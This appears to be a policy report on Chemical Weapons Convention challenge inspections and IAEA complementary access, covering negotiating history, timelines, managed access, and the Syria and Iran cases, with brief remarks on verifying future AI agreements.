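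Military secrecy is a better explanation. Unnamed Defense Department officials told reporters that they wanted to protect radar-evading Stealth aircraft and other advanced projects, according to CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare. Newsweek reported that the aircraft's skin contained special hardening chemicals, which inspectors might identify from a vapour sample. A diplomat in Geneva added that the senators who voted billions for these programmes wanted to know that the programmes would be safe. These are press reports with anonymous sources, but they agree with Covington, who described the allied position as deliberately weighted towards national security. The concern had also grown quickly. At the end of 1989, Bernauer had found that delegations worried mainly about company secrets and mentioned military ones only occasionally.

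At the time, the United States wanted much stricter inspection terms for Iraq than for itself. On 15 August, a month after the four countries presented their scheme, it voted for Resolution 707, which demanded that Iraq allow unrestricted access. The New York Times had already pointed out the contrast in an editorial. There were good reasons to treat Iraq more harshly, since it had used chemical weapons and had just lost a war that it started.

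France and Germany led the criticism in Geneva, while China and the non-aligned countries gave the scheme what Covington called surprising support. Martin Lancaster, a member of Congress who observed the talks, estimated that the scheme would cut the treaty's verifiability to "no better than 10 or 15 percent", though it is unclear what that figure measures. Even Britain kept its distance, describing the text to Parliament as American proposals that it had co-sponsored. Ten days after the scheme appeared, a British minister, Douglas Hogg, was still calling intrusive challenge inspections essential (Hansard, 1991).

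CBW Events reports that commentators noticed the United States had not yet held a practice inspection with managed access at any of its own secret sites. Britain had, and it was willing to allow more access. The practice inspections may have reassured the British, or Britain may have held them because it was already willing.

### The compromise of 1992

France proposed stronger terms, reportedly with support from the other Western countries and the Soviet Union. The Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, proposed a complete draft treaty as a compromise in March 1992, and the committee's German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, proposed another in June. The United States accepted von Wagner's draft on 23 July. The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997.

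| | American draft, 1984 | Four-country scheme, 1991 | Convention, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the inspection goes ahead? | A panel of five states | Not yet settled | The accuser, unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it |
| Which sites must admit inspectors? | Government sites and, from 1986, their suppliers | Any site, within limits set by the host | Any site, with managed access |
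| How long could entry take? | 48 hours from notice | Up to 6½ days of talks | Up to 108 hours from landing |
| Who has the final say on access inside? | The host may not refuse | The host | Nobody; the host and inspectors negotiate |

The governments met roughly halfway on timing but left open the 1989 question of who had the final say. According to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, a law journal article, the result is that the host cannot rightfully refuse an inspection but may be able to narrow its scope.

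### The clock

The convention sets out the procedure in Article IX and in Part X of its Verification Annex, reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, employs the inspectors, and its director-general chooses the team.

The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and the director-general at the same time. The state must describe the suspected violation and the information behind its concern, name the point of entry, and give the size and type of the site. It can withhold the exact location at first, as long as the director-general can give it to the host at least 12 hours before the team lands.

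The council also has 12 hours to block the inspection, which requires 31 of its 41 members to vote against it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Preparations continue while the council deliberates.

| Hours from the team's landing | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | The host has learned which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | The host has begun to record vehicles leaving the site |
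| 24 | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed a wider one |
| 36 | The host has brought the team to a perimeter, where the inspectors take over the watch on the exits |
| 108 | The host has let the team inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection has ended, unless the host agreed to extend it |

The perimeter is the line around the site, drawn at least ten metres outside any building. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose all of the requested one, so the host can keep inspectors further back without excluding any building from the site. The new line should also stay close to the requested one, for example by running a short, uniform distance from it or by leaving part of it in view.

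If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the alternative perimeter, the host's version becomes final. The host must still give access inside the original line, so it gains little from the dispute except time. The 36 hours for transport and 72 hours of talks add up to 108 hours after landing, or 120 hours (five days) after the shortest permitted notice. The inspection itself can then last up to 84 hours.

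For a declared site, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of landing. At declared weapons stores, weapons factories and chemical plants, the briefing before entry can take at most three more hours, so inspectors could be inside after 27 hours. The host can take up to four times as long to let them into an undeclared site, where a violator would be more likely to hide something. In March 1996 Iraq defied the Security Council by making UNSCOM wait outside a ministry for more than 17 hours. The convention would allow a host to keep inspectors waiting at the perimeter of an undeclared site for 72 hours.

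### Watching the exits

The negotiators tried to make up for the long wait by requiring monitoring of traffic leaving the site. From 12 hours after the inspectors land, the host must collect information on every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter by land, air or water. It can use traffic logs, photographs or video, or let inspectors collect the information. Inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the perimeter. They can film the exits, search departing vehicles under managed access and go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check for other exits. They may also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

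One large gap is that nobody has to record anything for the first 24 hours after the shortest notice, and until the inspectors arrive the host may be keeping the only log. Another is that inspectors have no right to search people or the private passenger cars they leave in. The 1989 working papers were stricter in places. They envisaged an advance team to stop anyone cleaning up the evidence, and searches of the host's vehicles entering as well as leaving.

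How much a host could remove in a day depends on what it is hiding. The Federation of American Scientists cited French statements that a militarily significant stock would contain at least about 1,000 tons of chemical agent, and it estimated that each ton of agent would require at least ten tons of artillery shells. At those figures, removing the shells from a depot would take 500 lorries carrying 20 tons each. A laboratory would be much easier to clear. The weights of an AI model would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and inspectors with these powers could not search the person carrying it.

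### What the host may hide, and what it owes

Inside the perimeter, the host and the inspectors negotiate over which places the team enters and what it does there. The host may point out sensitive areas at the opening briefing and ask for changes to the inspection plan at any stage. Paragraph 48 of Part X lists measures it may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
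- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers and electronics
- log off computers and switch off instruments that display data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present
- have inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a sensitive building
- in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site

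These are examples, so a host can propose others. The inspectors, for their part, must collect only what bears on the suspected violation and discard anything that proves irrelevant.

In return, the host has much the same duties as under the test-ban treaty. Paragraph 41 requires the host to allow the greatest degree of access it can, subject to its constitution and national security, but it may not use either to hide a violation. If the host gives less than full access, paragraph 42 requires it to make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern by other means. Under paragraph 49, it must also make every reasonable effort to show that each covered object and closed room has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

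"Every reasonable effort" is a vague standard, and the convention appoints nobody on site to judge whether the host has met it. In 1987 the Soviet Union was willing to let the accusing state decide. Under the final text, inspectors who think a host is stalling can only keep arguing until their 84 hours run out and then report it.

Managed access works reasonably well for chemical weapons because the host's secrets are usually separate from the evidence inspectors need. Inspectors looking for nerve agent lose little if the host covers a computer, since they can ask to test a sample or a drain. In a data center, the computers are the main evidence, and an AI agreement that copied paragraph 48 word for word would let the host cover them or log them off.

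### Random selective access

The idea of letting inspectors choose a share of the buildings came from the British trials. Cooper, who advised the British delegation on technical matters, writes in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that inspectors in the early trials had to fight for access "inch by inch". Sometimes they got into a building and found it empty, which made them more suspicious and more demanding.

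At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts instead let the inspectors choose any 20% of the storage bunkers in a highly secured area. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons, so the inspectors waited while staff covered the sensitive features, and someone checked that the staff carried nothing out. The inspectors never saw enough bunkers to work out what the whole area held. But the hosts could not have known which bunkers the inspectors would choose, so hiding chemical weapons in any of them would have risked discovery.

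The hosts used the method again in a building where Britain designed and made nuclear weapon components. They divided the building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors enter up to 20% of them. They also covered sensitive objects that were too small to conceal anything relevant. Although one of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, the team could not work out what the building was for.

Cooper argued that a free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them. That is too strong. If *k* of *N* zones contain something illicit and inspectors choose *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one is

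P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 40 zones and 8 choices, inspectors would find a single illicit zone only 20% of the time. They would have a 69% chance if there were 5 such zones and a 92% chance if there were 10. The method is good at exposing a violation that takes up much of a site and poor at finding one that fits in a room. It also assumes that inspectors would recognise the violation under the covers, and that the host could not move it after they had chosen.

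Cooper thought preparation mattered as much as the method. Each site should decide in advance the least it needed to hide, down to a particular part of a missile or room. It could open with a more restrictive offer, then allow more access until it reached that limit. A host that readily granted reasonable requests would also build goodwill, and the inspectors would probably leave sooner.

### The observer and the report

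The accusing state may ask to send an observer, either one of its own nationals or someone from a third country. The host should normally accept, but if it refuses, the final report must record the refusal. The observer travels to the perimeter, keeps in touch with the accusing state's embassy and hears from the team what it is finding. Inside the site, the observer sees only what the host allows. The observer can make recommendations, but the team decides what to do with them. This is close to what the non-aligned countries had wanted, since the accuser can watch the inspection without running it.

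The team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The council then considers whether the host violated the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the council must examine whether it should pay some of the costs, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's text of Article IX. The Soviet Union had proposed a stronger measure in 1987, compensation for the victims of abusive requests.

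### American limits on inspections at home

The United States ratified the convention four days before it took effect, and Congress later added further limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Before an inspection, the government must seek the consent of whoever owns or runs the site. If they refuse, the government needs a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection. A judge can issue one only on probable cause, meaning sworn evidence that a search is likely to turn up proof of a crime. For a routine inspection, the government needs only an administrative warrant, which is easier to get.

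The warrant requirement has some basis in the convention, because paragraph 41 lets a host take account of its constitution's rules on searches. But the requirement could still block an inspection. Bernauer reported that negotiators from countries with good satellites and spies had worried that a detailed request would expose their sources, and an accuser might be even less willing to give such information to an American judge. The US government might have only five days from the first notice to persuade the judge.

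The Act also forbids sending samples from an inspection in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Inspectors could still test them on site or in an American laboratory, but in the second case the accuser would have to trust a laboratory in the country it had accused.

The most sweeping limit is the president's power to deny an inspection of any US facility after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention contains no such exception. It lets a host protect its secrets during an inspection but still requires the host to give inspectors access within 108 hours. In 1991 the United States had asked for the host to have the final say, but other governments did not write that into the treaty. Congress gave the president that power anyway, so a president who turned inspectors away could be acting lawfully under US law while breaking the convention.

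## Why no state has requested a challenge inspection, and how Syria was inspected instead

By July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No member had requested an investigation of alleged use either, which is the convention's procedure for examining a place where someone has reportedly used chemical weapons. Governments have had many suspicions in that time. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks around the world.

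### How ready inspectors and hosts are

The OPCW still prepares for a challenge inspection. In the year before the update, 16 people attended its workshop on the two procedures, and 13 inspectors practised with live chemical agents in Slovakia. Inspectors can normally stay for only seven years, so the organisation keeps training new ones, and none of their colleagues has ever carried out a challenge inspection.

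The members themselves are less prepared. The convention obliges each of them to make standing arrangements for inspectors, and many have not.

| What each member must arrange | How many of the 193 members had done it by 31 May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Two-year, multiple-entry visas for inspectors, or no visa requirement | 144, including some that had only promised the visas |
| Designated points of entry | 142 |
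| Clearance numbers for non-scheduled aircraft | 66, of which 15 renew them every year; another 28 had explained how to get one quickly |
| Radio frequencies for the inspection team | 86 |

These gaps matter because the deadlines for reaching the site run from the moment the team lands. A host can take a week to issue a visa or clear an aircraft without using any of its 108 hours. The accuser must also name a point of entry in its request, and 51 members had not designated one. The missing paperwork probably does not explain why no state has made a request, since a government sure of its case would be unlikely to give up over a detail such as a radio frequency. But it does suggest that many governments do not expect to host a challenge inspection.

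### Practice inspections

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trial challenge inspections on their own territory, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the record of a workshop for 28 experts in Washington. Britain's trials included visits to nuclear weapons sites. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop that the main finding was that a host can give inspectors some access to any building, however sensitive, provided that it prepares the site carefully and sets limits.

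Walker also suggested that hosts use the paperwork domestic regulators already required to back up what they told inspectors. Hosts should be open about everything that was not secret, but inspectors felt steered when hosts seemed too helpful.

The British finding removes one common excuse for refusing entry, but the hosts wanted the exercise to work, and a state accused of hiding chemical weapons may not. The trials also used teams of only about ten, while the workshop's organisers estimated that their invented case, at a 700-acre chemical complex, would take 30 inspectors. Two airlines flew there daily from Amsterdam with ten free seats each, so the team would have needed two days of flights. The OPCW also had almost no separate money for such a mission and would have had to cut its routine inspections to pay for it.

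### Iran: the cost of showing the evidence

The United States never requested a challenge inspection, although around 2002 it repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, which Iran denied. In 2000 it had alleged that Iran held several thousand metric tons of chemical agent, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law student's article that argues for using the procedure. The United States did not object to challenge inspections in principle. In January 2002 John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called them an "indispensable tool" in a speech in Geneva.

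Tucker suggested that the United States did not want to reveal the intelligence behind its accusation. That is plausible because Iran sat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2002, so it would have received the evidence in an American request directly and could have looked for the source.

The United States may instead have lacked good enough evidence. A request for a challenge inspection must name a particular site, and a government can believe that a country has thousands of tons of nerve agent without knowing where they are. The public record does not show which explanation is right. In either case, accusing Iran in a speech carried little risk for the United States, while a request could have exposed a source or led inspectors to an innocent factory. Some proposals for AI agreements would avoid this problem by triggering inspections automatically.

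Fear of a retaliatory request may have mattered too. Cuba was already accusing the United States of violating the convention at its base at Guantanamo Bay. If Iran or Cuba had requested an inspection of an American military site, the president would have had to choose between admitting the inspectors and breaking the convention. But this explanation rests mostly on what analysts expect governments to fear. It also fits less well for accusers with no secret military programmes, because they have much less to lose.

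### Syria in 2018: the cost of finding nothing

On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, because states that knew enough to bomb the sites could also have drawn a perimeter around them.

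An accuser could justify its suspicion without revealing secret sources, because victims had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks. The videos showed that someone had used chemical weapons, but they didn't show what was inside a particular building.

The Barzah research centre outside Damascus, the target of 76 of the missiles, shows why an accuser might hesitate to request a challenge inspection. OPCW inspectors had been there twice in 2017 under a separate council decision and had found no banned chemicals and no sign of prohibited work. Greengarden thinks Syria may have cleaned up the site before they came. Syria learned on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would arrive ten days later, asked for a delay on security grounds, and let them in on 25 February. Even then, the inspectors did not inspect every area, although the council had demanded access to every building and room.

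A challenge inspection would have cut those five weeks to five days, added monitoring of the exits, and let the accuser ask to send an observer. It might still have found nothing. Chlorine has many lawful uses, and a stock of it breaks the convention only if someone intends to use it as a weapon. Another clean result at Barzah would have embarrassed the governments that wanted to bomb it. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, similarly said that if investigators went to Syria and found nothing, Russia would have "ammunition" against the OPCW. An inspection could also have taken more than eight days from notice to finish, and the three governments struck within seven days of the attack.

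Greengarden is less convincing about retaliation. He expects that the council would have blocked a retaliatory Syrian request as frivolous, but that would have taken 31 votes out of 41, the same high threshold he relies on to protect the American request. A Syrian request would have gone ahead if 11 members had declined to block it.

The threshold means that Russia, Syria's main ally, could not have stopped an inspection by itself. Greengarden counts 12 council members that had condemned Syria and backed the missile strikes, one more than needed to prevent the council from blocking a request. Russia could have delayed an inspection by arguing about procedure. With China and Iran, it has maintained that an accuser must first exhaust every form of consultation. The European Union disagrees, and the drafting history supports its view. An earlier draft said that members "shall" try to resolve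 their doubts by consultation, and negotiators changed this to "should, whenever possible".

Russia's protection would have mattered more if Syria had refused entry. The OPCW could have referred the refusal to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto. In February 2017, Russia and China had vetoed a resolution to impose sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons. Syria therefore had little reason to fear punishment for refusing, and if it had refused, its accusers would have shown that a state could block a challenge inspection without being punished.

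The OPCW's habit of deciding by consensus may also have discouraged requests. During the convention's first 15 years, its members rarely made important decisions any other way, according to Caves and Carus (2022) in *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order*. A challenge inspection, by contrast, begins with one member publicly accusing another, and each year without a request has made the first one look more drastic.

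### Experts by invitation

Governments have usually turned to milder procedures. In a technical assistance visit, a state invites OPCW experts to its territory to take samples and identify a chemical. Britain did this after the nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018. The OPCW has also sent special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine, and since 2014 a fact-finding mission has investigated reported attacks in Syria.

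The fact-finding mission reached Syria within days of the Douma attack, but dangerous conditions kept it out of the town for almost another week. It later concluded that the attackers had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine. It had no mandate to identify the attackers, so in June 2018 the OPCW's members created a separate team to do so.

These missions work well when the evidence is in a country that wants help, which largely explains why nobody has requested a challenge inspection over Ukraine. A challenge inspection in Russia could show what its army stores, but the samples and witnesses from an attack are mostly in Ukraine. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused Russia of habitually using prohibited chemicals in Ukraine, and backed a plan for OPCW experts to help Ukrainian investigators identify those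 responsible. Fenin (2026) reported in *Следствие везли*, for the Russian newspaper Izvestia, that Russia makes its own accusations against Ukraine and hopes OPCW experts will visit in 2027.

Others have proposed tougher action. Stricker (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, wanted the OPCW's council to suspend Russia's voting rights unless it demonstrated compliance within 90 days.

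Milder procedures are a poor substitute for a challenge inspection in Sudan, where the government itself has been investigating reports of chemical weapons use. In the same statement, Britain called on it to publish the findings without further delay. Letting the government investigate itself leaves a possible violator in charge of the evidence, which challenge inspections should prevent. The milder procedures would not have settled the American accusation against Iran either, because it concerned a hidden stockpile and there was no attack to investigate.

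### Whether an unused right deters

Bolton described the challenge inspection as a deterrent as well as a way to find facts. On this view, a government may decide against building a secret weapons plant because inspectors could arrive within days, even if they never do. Tucker reported a concern in 2002 that the right to request an inspection would lose its credibility and stop working as a deterrent unless a state used it soon. No state has requested one in the more than two decades since.

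The lack of requests proves neither side right, because there would be none whether the threat worked perfectly or nobody took it seriously. The American accusations against Iran are evidence against perfect deterrence, because at least one government thought a violation was under way and still made no request.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the governments the right is supposed to deter. Senior Iraqis, for example, said UN inspections had held back their weapons programmes. Officials or documents from another country might show that its leaders abandoned a plant, or kept it small, because they feared a challenge inspection. A weaker test would be whether states corrected their declarations after others hinted that they might request an inspection.

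Syria may soon provide some of this evidence, because its new government has given inspectors many documents from Assad's weapons programme. Assad's government kept undeclared weapons after joining the convention, so the right to request a challenge inspection clearly did not deter it enough. But Syria had built its arsenal before it joined, and getting a government to give up weapons is harder than dissuading it from starting to make them.

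### The access Syria promised in 2013

Syria agreed to join the convention under threat of force. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed about 1,400 people, and President Obama threatened a military strike. Russia urged Syria to join to prevent a strike, and it joined on 14 September.

Thirteen days later the OPCW's council adopted a special disarmament plan for Syria, and the Security Council backed it in Resolution 2118. The plan, as Greengarden quotes it, promised inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to "any and all sites in the Syrian Arab Republic". The resolution was binding, though not adopted under Chapter VII. The Security Council said it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply, but that would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

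The promised access went well beyond a challenge inspection. No state had to accuse Syria or name a site in advance, and the wording did not give Syria the 108 hours that a challenge inspection allows before inspectors must be let in. The terms were close to those the Security Council had set for Iraq after its defeat in war, although Syria had also joined a treaty.

As in Iraq, the order to declare and surrender weapons achieved a great deal. Syria declared 1,308 metric tons of chemical weapons, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Other states destroyed them, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). One inspector pointed out that his team could confirm the removal only of what Syria had declared.

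### Eleven years of obstruction

Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014 the OPCW identified 26 unresolved issues involving potentially large quantities of undeclared chemical agents and munitions. By May 2026 it had settled seven. Assad's forces also kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (July 2025) summed up the period as "11 years of obstruction by the former regime".

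The OPCW had few ways to punish this. In July 2020 its council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, identify the facilities used in three attacks in March 2017, and resolve the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of it. In April 2021 the conference of all members suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. The penalty was mild for a government that had used nerve agent on its own people, and Syria continued its obstruction.

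The Barzah delay shows that the wording of an access right can matter very little. Syria had promised inspectors immediate access to every site, but it delayed their visit to Barzah for almost four weeks, citing the danger from a war in which its own forces were fighting. Inspectors could not easily dismiss that excuse because the danger was real.

### After Assad

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government, which had the same legal obligations as his, promised to cooperate. OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025 and had been to more than 20 by May 2026. Syria had declared only four of the first 19, according to Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*, a repost of a UN briefing.

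The teams also interviewed Syrian weapons experts and collected samples, some of which showed that decaying barrels buried underground contained chemical warfare agents. The authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March.

The biggest discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of chemical munitions, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites in northern and central Syria. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the munitions included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The following month Syria amended its declaration to include a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

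Russia still defends the old government's record. At a Security Council meeting recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Russia's delegate said that the OPCW had politicised the issue and dragged it out for more than ten years. That is hard to believe, because the OPCW had spent those years warning that Syria was hiding munitions, and it found some within 14 months of getting a host government willing to help.

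Even with cooperation, inspection is slow. The OPCW suspects that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared ones were involved in the programme. At the pace of the first 14 months, visiting the remaining sites would take roughly five years. The authorities also cannot always keep evidence safe. Before a visit in the Aleppo area in January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation.

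War in the region has also interrupted the work. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The inspectors left Syria on 17 March and were back in the field by early May. Syria's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in September that Israeli attacks had at times stopped the visits completely. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect Syria ever to produce a fully accurate declaration.

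The OPCW has rewarded the progress anyway. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after doing everything the council had demanded in 2020. In November 2025 the members let the council take partial progress into account, and in July 2026 it restored Syria's rights. Sixty-six states sponsored the proposal, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, noted that Syria had not fully met the original test, since 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The council had a good reason to relax the test, because the new government would have had less incentive to keep helping if it had to answer every question about Assad's programme before regaining its rights.

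In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW supervision since 2014. Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November, the state news agency reported (Shatta 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

By then the OPCW was running out of money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that it lacked a quarter of its €83 million budget for 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, and the destruction work in Syria might have to stop. In September the American delegate had told the Security Council that a separate trust fund covered the expected cost of the Syrian missions through 2027. But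 those missions depend on the OPCW's inspectors and laboratories, and the organisation was struggling to pay for its ordinary work.

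## Complementary access under the IAEA Additional Protocol

No state has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection, but nuclear inspectors regularly visit places outside their routine inspections at short notice. The IAEA calls this complementary access and uses it to check that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. States accept it by signing an Additional Protocol, a supplement to their existing agreement with the agency.

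### What routine inspections missed

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards (accounts and inspections) on all its nuclear material. The standard safeguards agreement dates from the early 1970s and is known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

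Iraq had signed such an agreement. Inspectors visited agreed points inside the facilities Iraq had declared and had little information about the rest of the country. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history written for the US Department of Energy.

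The IAEA did have the right to request a special inspection, with access to any other location, if it considered its information and routine access inadequate. A state that objected could go to arbitration. But the Board of Governors, the committee of member states that oversees the agency, could call on the state to comply without delay and could report it to the Security Council, as Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) explain in the second volume of the history.

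### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea began admitting inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated several operations, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it declared. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) makes the stronger claim that North Korea had diverted plutonium and hidden this from inspectors.

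In February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The agency believed the sites held waste that could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea called them military sites and refused. The agency's Board, which had seen American satellite photographs of the sites, gave North Korea a month to comply.

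On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, without opening either site. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for two new reactors. The deal let it put off a full accounting of its past production until much of the reactor project was complete, which never happened. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

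The IAEA could not easily request a special inspection without accusing the state, because it first had to decide that the state's information was inadequate. Once the Board had backed the request, neither side could easily back down. A gentler procedure would probably not have got inspectors into the Yongbyon sites either, if North Korea was hiding the evidence there. But the IAEA also needed to look into odd buildings and small discrepancies in countries it had no reason to suspect of building a bomb, and a special inspection was too drastic for that.

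Germany still argued in December 1995 that special inspections were enough for serious cases, and that the agency needed a new "safeguards culture" more than new legal powers. This was partly right, because no gap in the law had kept inspectors out of Yongbyon. But states were unlikely to accept extra visits more readily while each request implied a grave suspicion.

### What the agency asked for and what states cut

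The IAEA could make some improvements under its existing agreements, such as testing for traces of nuclear material in places its inspectors already visited. Its permanent staff, the secretariat, concluded that other measures needed new consent from member states. States could have allowed these measures voluntarily, but they could also have withdrawn permission at any time. From July 1996 to April 1997, a committee of member states negotiated a model protocol based on the secretariat's draft.

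| What the secretariat proposed | What states agreed to | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on both imports and exports of nuclear equipment, with checks | Reports on exports, with no systematic checks | Cost and the burden on industry |
| Reports on all private research into making and processing nuclear fuel | Reports on private research in three sensitive areas, if the government can obtain them by "every reasonable effort" | Governments lacked the legal power to make companies report |
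| Access to declared places without having to state a purpose | Selective checks where there is nuclear material; elsewhere, only to resolve a question or inconsistency | Fear of frequent visits, especially to private firms |
| No notice for other buildings on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances | Escorts might not be able to open the buildings |
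| Environmental sampling over wide areas | The same, but only after the Board approves the method | The method was unproven and possibly expensive |

The most important dispute was over the purpose of access. Japan, Brazil and Egypt wanted inspectors to use the new right only to resolve a question or inconsistency in a state's declaration. Australia, Sweden and others objected that this would defeat the purpose of access at nuclear sites. Under the Japanese proposal, inspectors in Iraq would have had to find an inconsistency before asking to see a neighboring building.

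The committee settled this by distinguishing places with nuclear material from places without it. Governments already closely regulated the places with nuclear material, so they could promise access to them without many new powers over private property.

States also removed a restriction on access that the secretariat had proposed. Its drafts had allowed a government to take account of constitutional limits on searches when inspectors wanted to enter places without nuclear material. Germany proposed extending this to all places, and 17 countries spoke against it. Australia argued that a state could not accept a treaty and then use its domestic circumstances to escape its duties. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the final protocol does not mention constitutions in its articles on access.

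The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, on 15 May 1997.

### The declaration: Article 2

Under INFCIRC/153, states mainly reported their stocks and movements of nuclear material. Article 2 of the protocol requires them to describe their whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, fuel and enrichment plants, waste, every building on a nuclear site, and plans for the next ten years. They must also report research on nuclear fuel production and processing that involves no nuclear material, if the government funds, specifically authorises or controls it.

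A state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report private research on enriching uranium, reprocessing used fuel (which separates out plutonium) and treating certain highly radioactive wastes. The same standard applies if the agency asks about activities at a place near a nuclear site that might be connected with the site. Mexico warned that the phrase could create loopholes, but Britain and the committee's chairman insisted that it was a serious obligation.

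States must also report who makes certain equipment and on what scale. About half of the listed items concern enrichment. The protocol's equipment lists omit equipment for building the weapon itself and dual-use items, which have both nuclear and other applications. The declaration gives inspectors far more places to ask about, but a government could still design a bomb without using anything on the lists.

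### Where inspectors may go: Articles 4, 5 and 6

Article 4 says that the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically" try to verify the declaration. The committee never defined those words, and some delegates could not see a difference between them. The general aim was to stop inspectors from auditing every entry, as they do with nuclear material accounts. Germany suggested random sampling, but the United States objected, and the final text lets the agency use its judgement to choose which places to visit.

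A state's duty to give access weakens as inspectors move away from declared nuclear material.

| Place | Reason for access | What if the state cannot give access? | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building or other place on a nuclear site | To check selectively for undeclared material or activities | The text allows no substitute | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
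| Other declared places with nuclear material, such as mines and waste stores | The same | The text allows no substitute | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, examine records |
| Closed nuclear facilities | To confirm that they have closed | The text allows no substitute | The same as on a nuclear site |
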